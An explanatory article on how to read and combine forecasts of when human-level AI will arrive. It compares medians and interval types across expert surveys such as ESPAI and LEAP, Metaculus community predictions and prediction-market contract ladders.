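# Combining medians and confidence intervals from human-level AI timeline forecasts

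## What medians and intervals mean in an AI timeline forecast

An AI timeline forecast estimates when machines will match people across some broad range of work. Research organisations survey thousands of AI researchers or question a smaller standing panel of experts. Forecasting platforms collect estimates from volunteers, and traders on prediction markets buy and sell contracts whose prices serve as rough probabilities. The public mostly sees a single year, the median, sometimes with a range of years around it. An early difficulty in combining these forecasts is that "median" and "interval" mean different things in different publications.

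The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) derived a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 from the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. HLMI is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers answered the newest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The year for a 50% chance had moved to 2042 in that round, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

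### The probability curve

A year like 2047 is one point on a probability curve. For each year t, the curve's height F(t) is the probability that HLMI has arrived by the end of that year. This curve is called a cumulative distribution function, or CDF. It can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It need not reach 100% by the last year shown, and the remainder is the probability that HLMI arrives later or never.

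An invented forecaster, Carla, gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. A quantile is the year by which her probability reaches a stated level, so her 10% quantile is 2030 and her 90% quantile is 2070. Her median is the 50% quantile, 2040, which means she thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never.

The median is easy to mistake for the middle of the range or the most likely year. Carla puts 40% of her probability on the ten years from 2030 to 2040 and another 40% on the thirty years from 2040 to 2070. That averages about 4% for each year of the 2030s and about 1.3% for each year from then to 2070. Her median is 2040, but the middle of her range is 2050, and the year she finds most likely is probably before 2040. Most timeline forecasts are skewed this way, with much of the probability in the early years and a long tail.

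The long tail is also why people in this field report medians and seldom means. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers from the 2023 survey. Among respondents whom AI Impacts asked for the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. A few people gave enormous numbers, which raised the means far more than the medians.

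### Three ranges that all pass for a confidence interval

The table adds four colleagues to Carla's example. It lists each person's 50% date and the height of their curve in three different years. The bottom row gives the same values for the curve produced by averaging the five probabilities for each year, which is one of several ways to combine them.

| | 50% date | By 2030 | By 2042 | By 2100 |
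|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2033 | 25% | 83% | 99% |
| Ben | 2036 | 12% | 70% | 97% |
| Carla | 2040 | 10% | 55% | 96% |
| Dan | 2050 | 3% | 34% | 92% |
| Eva | 2075 | 0% | 8% | 66% |
| Averaged curve | 2042 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The **forecast interval** is the range of years that holds a stated share of the probability. Carla's 80% forecast interval runs from 2030 to 2070, while the averaged curve's runs from 2030 to 2100.

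The **respondent spread** is how far apart different people's answers are. The middle half of the five 50% dates runs from 2036 (Ben) to 2050 (Dan). This spread doesn't include each person's uncertainty about their own answer, so if all five had named 2040, it would be zero, even if each had said their date might be off by forty years.

The **sampling interval** reflects the uncertainty from having only five people's answers. Suppose the five were drawn at random from a large population of experts, and we want to estimate that population's median answer. Each person's answer has an even chance of falling below the median, so the chance that all five fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, about 6%. In the other 94% of draws, the population's median lies between the lowest and highest answers, so the 94% sampling interval is 2033 to 2075.

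The same five people therefore yield three intervals, 2030–2100, 2036–2050 and 2033–2075, and a careless writer could call any of them a "confidence interval". The share each interval covers also matters. The respondent spread above covers half of the people, while the forecast interval covers 80% of the probability, which explains part of the difference in width.

The table also contains two medians. The middle person's 50% date is 2040, but the averaged curve doesn't reach 50% until 2042, because Eva's late dates pull the average probability down. Published surveys report both kinds. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the median of its respondents' answers, which was a one in two chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The 2047 date from Grace and colleagues is the other kind. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's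 three answers, averaged the 1,714 curves for the HLMI question, and took the year at which the average crossed 50%. Quite possibly, hardly anyone in the survey would have named 2047. Later summaries tend to omit this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, says in its summary that the survey "puts the median at 2047", which a newcomer would naturally read as the middle expert's answer.

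In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, the economists Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) used "consensus" for the agreement among different people's single-number predictions and "uncertainty" for the width of each person's own probability distribution. In American surveys from 1969 to 1981, the same forecasters gave both kinds of prediction for national output and prices. Their single-number predictions generally varied less than the uncertainty they reported, most clearly over short horizons, so anyone who used disagreement to measure uncertainty would have been overconfident.

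An averaged curve contains both ingredients, and for quantities with a finite variance the two simply add up:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose one forecaster's distribution is centred on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each distribution then has a variance of 100. The two means each lie 10 years from their midpoint, so the variance between them is also 100. The average of the two distributions therefore has a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14 years. Half of that variance comes from the forecasters' individual uncertainty, and a report that gave only the gap between their forecasts would leave it out.

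### What more respondents change

Suppose 500 people answer instead of five, with opinions spread in the same pattern. A quarter of their 50% dates fall between Ana's and Ben's, a quarter between Ben's and Carla's, and so on up to Eva's, and their probabilities fall in between in the same way. The middle half of the 50% dates still runs from 2036 to 2050. The averaged curve barely changes, giving about 9% by 2030, 51% by 2042 and 92% by 2100, so its 80% forecast interval still runs from about 2030 into the 2090s.

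With 500 respondents, the 95% sampling interval for the population's median runs from about 2039 to 2042, compared with a width of 42 years for five respondents. With 2,000 respondents, it is a little over a year wide. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so quadrupling the sample roughly halves it. The larger sample shows more precisely what the population thinks, but individual respondents are still just as uncertain about HLMI and disagree with each other as much as before.

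Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the number of participants rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues drew the averaged HLMI curves for both years on one chart, each inside a shaded 95% band, and the 2023 band is thinner. The caption attributes this to the larger sample, which gives a more precise estimate of the average respondent's view, and not to "respondents' predictions converging". Nearly four times as many participants would be enough to roughly halve such a band even if opinion stayed as divided as before. The paper also charts dozens of milestones with similar-looking bars, but these are forecast intervals, running from the 25% to the 75% point of each averaged curve. According to that chart's caption, the bars show the participants' own uncertainty, not estimation uncertainty. Someone copying "the interval" out of the paper could therefore pick up either kind.

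The shaded band is a bootstrap interval. An analyst draws a new set of respondents at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, and averages their curves. After doing this many times, the analyst keeps the range that holds 95% of the averages. Adamczewski calls this band "radically more narrow" than the range that holds 95% of the individual curves, which would cover almost the entire plot. He suspects that some casual readers misread the band, though he does not accuse the survey's authors of doing so. He replaced it with a band showing the middle half of the individual curves, the widest range that he still found informative.

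He pooled the questions about automating all tasks and all occupations and took the median of the experts' curves at each year, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. But for 2048, a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. The thin band around the average doesn't show this spread. He cautions that answers in this survey shift a good deal with the wording of the question, so part of the spread reflects unstable opinions more than settled disagreement.

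### Summarising opinion and forecasting the event

A person may combine forecasts to summarize what the forecasters think or to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. These goals are easy to confuse because the result of either is a year or a probability distribution over years.

Imagine that every AI researcher alive answered the survey, honestly and on the same day. The sampling interval would shrink to nothing, since no one would be left to sample, and the question of what researchers think would have an exact answer. The arrival date of HLMI would be about as uncertain as it was the day before. In symbols, let m be the median of the people who answered, M the median of the whole population they came from, and T the year in which HLMI actually arrives. The error of m as a forecast is

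T − m = (T − M) + (M − m)

A sampling interval reflects M − m, the error from surveying only some of the people, but not T − M, the error of the profession as a whole. If most researchers rely on the same mistaken extrapolation and their forecasts are ten years too late, surveying five thousand of them instead of five will narrow the interval but leave the median about ten years too late.

Nobody can measure the size of T − M before the event, but there are signs that it is not small. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, some fourteen months apart, the averaged curve's 50% year for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., in the version published by the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025) reports a test of this change among respondents who had named years for given probabilities. Sampling chance could hardly explain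 it (p = 0.0001). Researchers had changed their minds, which may have been a sensible response to a remarkable year in AI, but a sampling interval around the 2022 figure did not account for a thirteen-year shift of this kind.

Grace and colleagues are cautious about the second question. Their respondents are experts in AI research with no known skill at forecasting, and subject experts have forecast poorly in other fields. The answers differ so widely that only a limited number of them can be near the truth, and seemingly unimportant changes of wording change them a lot. Grace and colleagues also note that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate in other contexts, but they leave open how far this applies to AI timelines.

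The first question is worth answering even if the answer to the second is poor. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads it, gives two reasons for collecting researchers' guesses even where they are probably not a reliable forecast. The guesses can refute claims about what the profession believes, for instance that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe. Policy also rests on guesses about the future anyway, so it is better to have those of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. A sampling interval, along with the respondent spread, is the right thing to report when refuting claims about what the profession believes.

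The forecast interval of the combined curve is the natural candidate for answering "when will it happen?", since it concerns the date itself. But it summarizes what the pooled forecasters believe about the date. Using it as one's own forecast assumes that the pool is calibrated, meaning that over many questions about 80% of its 80% intervals would contain the truth. Forecasters of elections or inflation can check this against hundreds of past cases. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Someone who doubts the pool's calibration has reason to widen or shift the interval, but surveying more people won't show by how much.

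## Which surveys and expert panels to include

Many people and organisations have published forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but few have published enough detail for others to combine their figures. A forecast is usable if its publisher reports the event being forecast, the sampling frame (the list the organisers invited people from), at least two quantiles, and when people answered.

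Forecasts depend heavily on which event respondents are asked about. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about HLMI and others about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. A forecast for "AGI" that doesn't define the term could be about an event close to either one.

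The sampling frame shows whose opinion a median describes, and it is needed to calculate a response rate. A poll on social media has no known response rate because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't reply. Their reasons for not replying are also unknown.

A single quantile doesn't show how wide a forecast is. Suppose two forecasts both have a median of 2045, but the first gives a 10% chance by 2028 and the second gives 10% by 2040. They differ sharply over the next few years, but someone who had only the medians would have to guess the rest of both distributions.

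As for dates, ESPAI's thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 shows how far out of date an undated forecast could be.

A recent survey can still be unsuitable if it doesn't record how uncertain each respondent is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the technology outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 22% answered that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. Each respondent picked one band, so adding up these shares would show how answers are spread across respondents rather than the probability of AGI by each date. A researcher who chose "three to five years" may have been nearly certain or may have been guessing, and the published figures don't show which.

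### The candidates

The table shows the current forecasts that come closest to meeting the four conditions. The ESPAI 2024 figures are from the press report in Portfolio (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (generalists selected for high accuracy on past questions). The LEAP figures are from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

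| Pool | Fieldwork | Invited | Answered | Timing answers | Event | Published points | How combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 1,714 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Mean of fitted curves |
| ESPAI 2023, same survey | October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 774 | FAOL | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Mean of fitted curves |
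| ESPAI 2024, authors at the same venues | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 analysed | Not stated | HLMI; FAOL | 50% by 2042; 50% by 2098 | Not stated |
| LEAP Wave 8, experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Standing panel | Not stated | Not stated | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Median expert |
| LEAP Wave 8, superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Standing panel | Not stated | Not stated | Same as for the experts | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | Median superforecaster |

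### How 18,459 invitations became 1,714 answers

ESPAI's 2047 date is based on answers from far fewer people than the 2,778 that news reports usually cite. AI Impacts began with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed. From the remaining 18,459 addresses, 3,270 people opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question. The HLMI curve uses answers from 1,714 of them, and the FAOL curve uses answers from 774.

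The drop from 18,459 people invited to 2,778 respondents is much more worrying than the drop from 2,778 to 1,714. People chose whether to respond, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts randomly chose which questions each respondent saw, to keep the survey short, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. So the 1,714 should closely resemble the 2,778, and the smaller number mainly widens the sampling interval.

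Data cleaning accounts for some of the loss. Across all the milestone questions, Grace and colleagues removed roughly 8% of the answers, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time. They kept answers such as "never" and entered them as 100 million years. Dropping these answers would have made respondents look more confident that HLMI will arrive.

About 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not respond, so the population's median could in principle be decades away from the respondents' median. To guard against this, AI Impacts paid participants $50, after a pilot in which payment had clearly raised the response rate, and described the topic in its invitations only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among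 the respondents as among the non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Most of the traits it checked had no statistically significant association with people's answers about HLMI, though region did.

Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive, which is also reassuring, because it means that enthusiasts and worriers evidently did not dominate the survey. But these checks only cover characteristics that an outsider can look up. Two researchers with the same employer and the same number of citations may differ in whether they think such forecasts are worth sixteen minutes of their time, and those who don't could also expect HLMI to arrive later.

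A high response rate, even 100%, also can't make up for people missing from the list. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

### The newest round and its missing quantile

The 2024 round is the obvious choice for a combination made today, but the press report gives only the 50% years, which isn't enough to meet the two-quantile condition. The remedy is to use AI Impacts' own publication or, better still, the individual answers, which AI Impacts has released in anonymised form for 2023. Someone who has only the press figures can use the whole 2023 curve, or keep 2042 as the median and take the shape from the 2023 curve. Calling either of these "the 2024 forecast" requires a note explaining the substitution.

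The number of people behind the 2042 date is also uncertain. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. If the same share of these respondents answered the HLMI question as in 2023, the new median is based on about 970 people's answers.

### Successive rounds of one survey

ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the first round in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 and later to 2042. Some publications, including Portfolio, give 2059 for the 2022 round, based on the same answers. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote to their preprint that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved the result by a year.

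AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same, which makes the rounds easy to compare. The sampling frame grew from two conferences in 2022 to six venues in 2023, but 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original two conferences, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The wider frame therefore doesn't explain the thirteen-year drop.

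A combination should use one round per survey, normally the newest that meets the conditions. Averaging the four comparable rounds gives about 2052, ten years later than the newest result, because half of the weight goes to opinions from before the drop. Many of the researchers have also taken the survey more than once, so the average would mix their current views with views they have since given up. The older rounds are still useful as evidence of how fast opinion changes.

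Averaging rounds can make sense when a panel is small and the rounds are only a few months apart, because chance then moves the median a good deal between rounds, while opinion may have barely changed. This argument is weak for ESPAI, which has large samples and gaps of a year or more between rounds.

Treating each publication as a separate survey can also cause double counting. Sarma and colleagues name five works as major surveys, but three of them report ESPAI results. The 2022 round appears twice, in its original report and in the later journal article that covers both 2022 and 2023. If someone took one median from each work, three of the five medians would come from ESPAI.

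The opposite mistake is to treat a different survey as another round. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that the 2019 survey changed the definition of HLMI and many other questions. Its result belongs in a separate pool because it forecasts a differently defined event.

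### A standing panel

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes of mind from changes in who answered. ESPAI's median can move for either reason. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, using a scale on which each level stands for a more important kind of technology. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, changed forecasts raised the experts' average from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

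The figure of 264 is also the only count of experts and superforecasters in the institute's summary. The two groups together had at least that many members, but 264 is not the number who answered the AGI question. Without the number of respondents to that question in each group, nobody can calculate a sampling interval for the 2050 or 2047 medians.

LEAP panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then said when this would happen if it happens at all. The years 2039, 2050 and 2065 therefore leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, which has to be added back when combining forecasts. For the superforecasters, the 80% figure serves as a second quantile, so their forecast narrowly qualifies for inclusion.

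The definition requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. But a footnote in the same summary sets a different standard, describing AGI as exceeding "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The full question text should settle such conflicts. For the panel's early waves, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes appendices with the survey questions and the results for each.

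Checking the question can matter for the headline number too. *Introducing LEAP*, a post that presented the panel's first results, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. A commenter argued that the institute had misreported the answers to this question, which covered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. A person who copied the 23% from the summary would have no way to notice this possible error.

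LEAP runs monthly, so a later wave may repeat the AGI question. That wave would then replace Wave 8, just as a new ESPAI round replaces an old one.

### Very small and very old pools

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had small pools of forecasters, and we can learn little from such pools about the groups they came from. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general among its participants. The pools for AI timelines were even smaller, with about 33 superforecasters, 24 experts and 9 domain experts.

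With nine answers ordered from earliest to latest, the 96% sampling interval for the population's median runs from the second answer to the eighth, leaving out only the earliest and latest. With 33 answers, an interval of about the same confidence runs from the eleventh to the twenty-third. That is a much smaller share of the group, but still more than a third of it. Both calculations assume that the participants were a random sample, which is doubtful for people who volunteered for a long tournament.

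The tournament's results on extinction risk show the same problem. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the 95% sampling interval ran from 0.49% to 10%, so its upper end was about twenty times its lower end.

A small pool can still be worth including if its members are unusually skilled. The tournament's larger weakness today is its age, since its participants answered before ESPAI's thirteen-year drop. Müller and Bostrom's survey has the same problem. It gives 50% and 90% dates for a stated event, but its respondents answered in 2012 and 2013. Both sources are too old for a current combination, though they belong in a history of opinion.

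The age limit for surveys is a matter of judgment. In October 2026, a two-year limit would barely include ESPAI 2024 and would exclude ESPAI 2023. Anyone who has to use the 2023 curve should at least show how the result changes without it.

### People who sit in several pools

LEAP recruits leading AI scientists, many of whom presumably publish at the venues whose authors ESPAI surveys, so some people probably appear in both. Outsiders can only partly check this, because the 2023 ESPAI preprint lists only the participants who agreed to be thanked by name, and the released answers are anonymous.

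Double counting people who answered both ESPAI and LEAP hardly matters. Suppose a combination gives each pool half the weight, and ESPAI has 1,714 people and LEAP an assumed 200. Each LEAP member then gets 0.25% of the total weight, and a member who also answered ESPAI gets another 0.03%.

Overlap between small panels is more serious. If two panels of 30 people share 20 members, they contain 40 different people. Giving the panels equal weight means the 20 shared members, half of the people, carry two thirds of the weight. An analyst who has the individual answers can keep only each person's most recent forecast. Otherwise it is safer to use only one of the panels, or to give the two together the weight of one.

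Removing duplicates doesn't make the pools independent, since experts who have never met may have read the same papers and watched the same product launches.

### Dates from individual commentators

Some collections of timelines list individuals' forecasts alongside surveys. Grace and colleagues, for example, include medians of 2040 from Ajeya Cotra (stated in 2022) and 2060 from Holden Karnofsky (stated in 2021) with their own survey results. Both wrote at length about their reasoning, which a survey respondent can't do in a few minutes, but each adds only one person's forecast to a combination.

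Adding one person to the 1,714 in ESPAI's HLMI curve moves the average probability for any year by at most 0.06 percentage points. Treating that person as one of three equally weighted pools instead gives their forecast a third of the total weight.

Well-known commentators are also not a random sample of any group, because journalists quote people who hold striking views or run important companies. Portfolio, summarising LEAP, notes that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. Adding each laboratory head as a separate pool would therefore move the combined forecast earlier simply because those people are famous.

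Someone who wants the views of laboratory heads can build a proper pool by fixing the list of laboratories in advance, asking all their heads the same question in the same month, requesting at least two quantiles from each, and counting the refusals.

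## Reading arrival dates from forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Surveys such as ESPAI go out of date between rounds, while figures on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket can change daily.

Writers often treat forecasting platforms and prediction markets as the same thing. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues write that "prediction markets" put central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, but the only platform their summary names for such dates is Metaculus, which rejects the "prediction market" label in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Combining the report's "market" date with a Metaculus date could therefore count the same forecasters twice.

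### How Metaculus combines its forecasters' curves

On a date question, each Metaculus forecaster draws a whole probability curve, using sliders that set the position and width of up to five overlapping humps. The site calls the combined result the Community Prediction. In its FAQ, Metaculus explains that it keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest. It then gives each one a weight that grows with n:

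weight of forecast n ∝ e^√n

The FAQ is less clear about how Metaculus combines the weighted forecasts. Its introduction describes the Community Prediction as "based on the median of user forecasts weighted by recency", but a later passage mentions "a median or a weighted aggregate", depending on the type of question. Metaculus uses the median for yes/no questions, and for date questions it averages the heights of the curves at each date, using the weights above. The choice matters because averaging put the 50% date for Carla and her four colleagues two years later than the middle person's.

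The order in which people forecast matters too. With five forecasters, the most recent forecast gets 32% of the weight and the oldest gets 9%. The weighted average gives a 39% chance by 2042 if Ana forecast first and Eva last, with the others in between, but 60% if they made the same forecasts in the reverse order.

On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half of the weight, and the newest 190 carry about 90%. According to the FAQ, when N people have already forecast, roughly √N must forecast or update to change the Community Prediction substantially, which is about 42 people here. A random sample of 1,800 equally weighted people would give a much more precise estimate of the average opinion than these weights do. The weighted forecasts are equivalent to those of about 160 equally weighted people, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by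 the sum of the squared weights.

The number of forecasters shown on the Metaculus page is a poor guide to how many people shaped the current date. It counts each person once, whether they have revised their forecast fifty times or made one in 2020 and never came back. Metaculus records the number of forecasts separately in its data feed.

By default, a Metaculus forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner updates or reaffirms it. The two best-known AI questions opened in 2020 and close around 2200, so a forecast on them lasts about eighteen years, and one made on opening day would stand until 2038. Only the recency weights keep such old forecasts from dominating the result.

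### The current Metaculus dates

Both questions are about when a single AI system will first pass a list of tests. For the "weakly general" question, the system must pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, score well in SAT mathematics and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge well. The "first general AI system" question requires a harder Turing test, in which judges question the system for two hours using text, images and audio. The system must also answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

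Of the two, only the "first general" question is a plausible stand-in for human-level AI, and even that is debatable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the question's definition both too strict, because it includes robotics, and too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

The table combines several readings of the two questions. The summer 2025 readings come from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The October 2025 values come from a question page by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020), and the spring 2026 values come from copies kept by Longterm Wiki. The newest medians come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026.

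| Question | Date of reading | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | 18 July 2025 | 28 Dec 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 | 1,663 |
| Weakly general | April 2026 | Not shown | 11 Apr 2028 | Not shown | About 1,700 |
| Weakly general | 26 July 2026 | Not shown | 23 Aug 2028 | Not shown | About 1,800 |
| First general | 9 Aug 2025 | 28 Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 1,741 |
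| First general | 30 Oct 2025 | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | About 1,800 |
| First general | 15 Mar 2026 | Not shown | Sep 2032 | Not shown | About 1,800 |
| First general | 26 July 2026 | Not shown | Oct 2032 | Not shown | About 1,900 |

The range beside the Metaculus median is a forecast interval from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The summer 2025 readings also put a 1.4% to 1.5% probability on dates after the end of the scale, around 2200, and a combined forecast should include that probability. The question page has a cumulative view that shows the probability of arrival by any date, so readers don't need to estimate the rest of the curve from the median and the two percentiles.

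Between August and October 2025, the "first general" median shifted later by eleven months and its 75% point by three and a half years. A few dozen active forecasters can shift the result, so a change this large over twelve weeks may partly reflect who happened to visit the site. Someone combining forecasts could average several readings from the past few months to reduce this effect.

The "weakly general" median shows another effect of old forecasts. In July 2025 the curve gave a 25% chance by 28 December 2025, and that date passed with the question still open. Removing that 25% and scaling the remaining 75% up to 100% moves the median to the old curve's 62.5% point. Linear interpolation between the published quantiles puts that point in late 2028, close to the median a year later, which was August 2028. Much of the apparent slippage could therefore come from time passing without the event,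 even if no forecaster became more pessimistic. Before using a Metaculus curve for a question that is still open, an analyst should check whether it assigns any probability to past dates and, if so, apply the same correction.

### Turning a ladder of contracts into a curve

A yes/no contract on a prediction market typically pays $1 if an event happens by a certain date and nothing otherwise. If Yes costs 20 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is above 20% expects to profit by buying it, and one who thinks it is lower expects to profit by buying No for 80 cents. The price in cents is roughly the probability in percent.

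Contracts on the same event with different deadlines give points on a cumulative probability curve. If "by end 2027" costs 20 cents and "by end 2030" costs 45 cents, then F(2027) = 20% and F(2030) = 45%. The probability that the event happens in 2028, 2029 or 2030 is the difference, 25%. The prices don't show how that 25% is divided among the three years.

The remaining 55% covers both arrival after the last contract's date and no arrival at all. Rescaling the ladder to reach 100% in 2030 is a mistake. The market's median is "after 2030", and a more exact date requires an assumption about the tail or another forecast.

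Prices for different deadlines are sometimes out of order. If "by end 2027" costs 30 cents and "by end 2028" costs 27, the prices imply that the event is more likely to happen by the earlier date than by the later one, which is impossible. A trader could buy No on 2027 for 70 cents and Yes on 2028 for 27. At least one of these contracts must pay $1, so the trader spends 97 cents and gets back at least $1. But a profit of 3 cents after fifteen months is less than the same money would earn in a savings account at 4% a year, so traders may not correct the error.

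An analyst who meets such prices should check that both contracts have the same resolution criteria and that the quotes come from the same moment. The last trade in a quiet market may be weeks old, so the midpoint between the best current offers to buy and to sell is a better guide. If the prices are still out of order, the usual fix is to replace both with their average, 28.5%. A contract with much more money behind it should get more weight. If the 2027 contract gets three times the weight, both prices become about 29%.

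### What the real contracts look like

Actual markets on AGI offer far less than this ladder. Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. Struct's trading data page, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, shows that 504 traders had traded $78,000 on it by 11 June 2026, an average of about $155 each. The market had only $9,139 of liquidity that day, so one person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price a long way.

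According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, Polymarket's earlier contract, which had a 2025 deadline, attracted 1,000 traders and $358,000. Its last Yes trades were at 0.1 cents. Even if the two contracts are treated as a series of deadlines, they give no probabilities for years after 2026, because one has expired and the other ends that year. Both also depend on what one company announces, so a price of 5 cents would not mean a 5% chance of human-level AI.

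Bettors put far more money on AI events that will be settled soon than on the arrival of AGI. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the release of OpenAI's latest model, on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, reached nearly $10 million in a week. That is more than a hundred times the volume of the 2026 AGI contract.

Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the resolution criteria of Metaculus's "first general AI system" question. In April 2026, it had 23 traders, a volume of 12,000 mana (Manifold's play money) and an expected year of 2036. Metaculus's median at about the same time was 2032. Part of this gap may come from comparing a mean, Manifold's expected year, with a median. Manifold traders can also look up the Metaculus forecast before they bet, so entering both as separate pools would add little information.

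### The cost of locked-up money

Buying a contract ties up money until the contract pays, which makes long-dated prices harder to interpret. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the contract ends in four years. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to 1.04⁴, or about $1.17, so the contract is worth buying only if it returns at least that much on average for each dollar spent.

Let q be the trader's probability, r the yearly return forgone and T the number of years. The trader gains by buying Yes only when

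price of Yes < q / (1 + r)^T

and by buying No only when

price of Yes > 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

For a trader who thinks Yes has a 45% chance, a Yes contract is worth at most 0.45/1.17, or about 38.5 cents. A No contract is worth at most 0.55/1.17, or 47 cents, so buying No makes sense only when Yes is priced above about 53 cents. The trader has no reason to trade between 38.5 and 53 cents, so any price in that range is consistent with a 45% belief.

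A reader of the market has to infer traders' beliefs from the price. If Yes costs 45 cents, anyone whose probability lies between about 36% and 53% will not trade. For the 20-cent contract with fifteen months to run, the range is only 16% to 21%. The same ladder of contracts therefore gives a fairly precise estimate for 2027 and an imprecise one for 2030.

The effect is lopsided for unlikely events. A trader who gives an event a 1% chance within four years won't buy No until Yes rises above about 15 cents. Traders therefore have no reason to correct contracts on very early arrival, which can stay overpriced for years and make human-level AI seem closer than traders believe it is.

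The calculation slightly overstates the cost of buying Yes, because a Yes contract pays as soon as the event happens. If the trader expects that to take two and a half years on average, the limit for buying Yes rises from 38.5 to about 41 cents.

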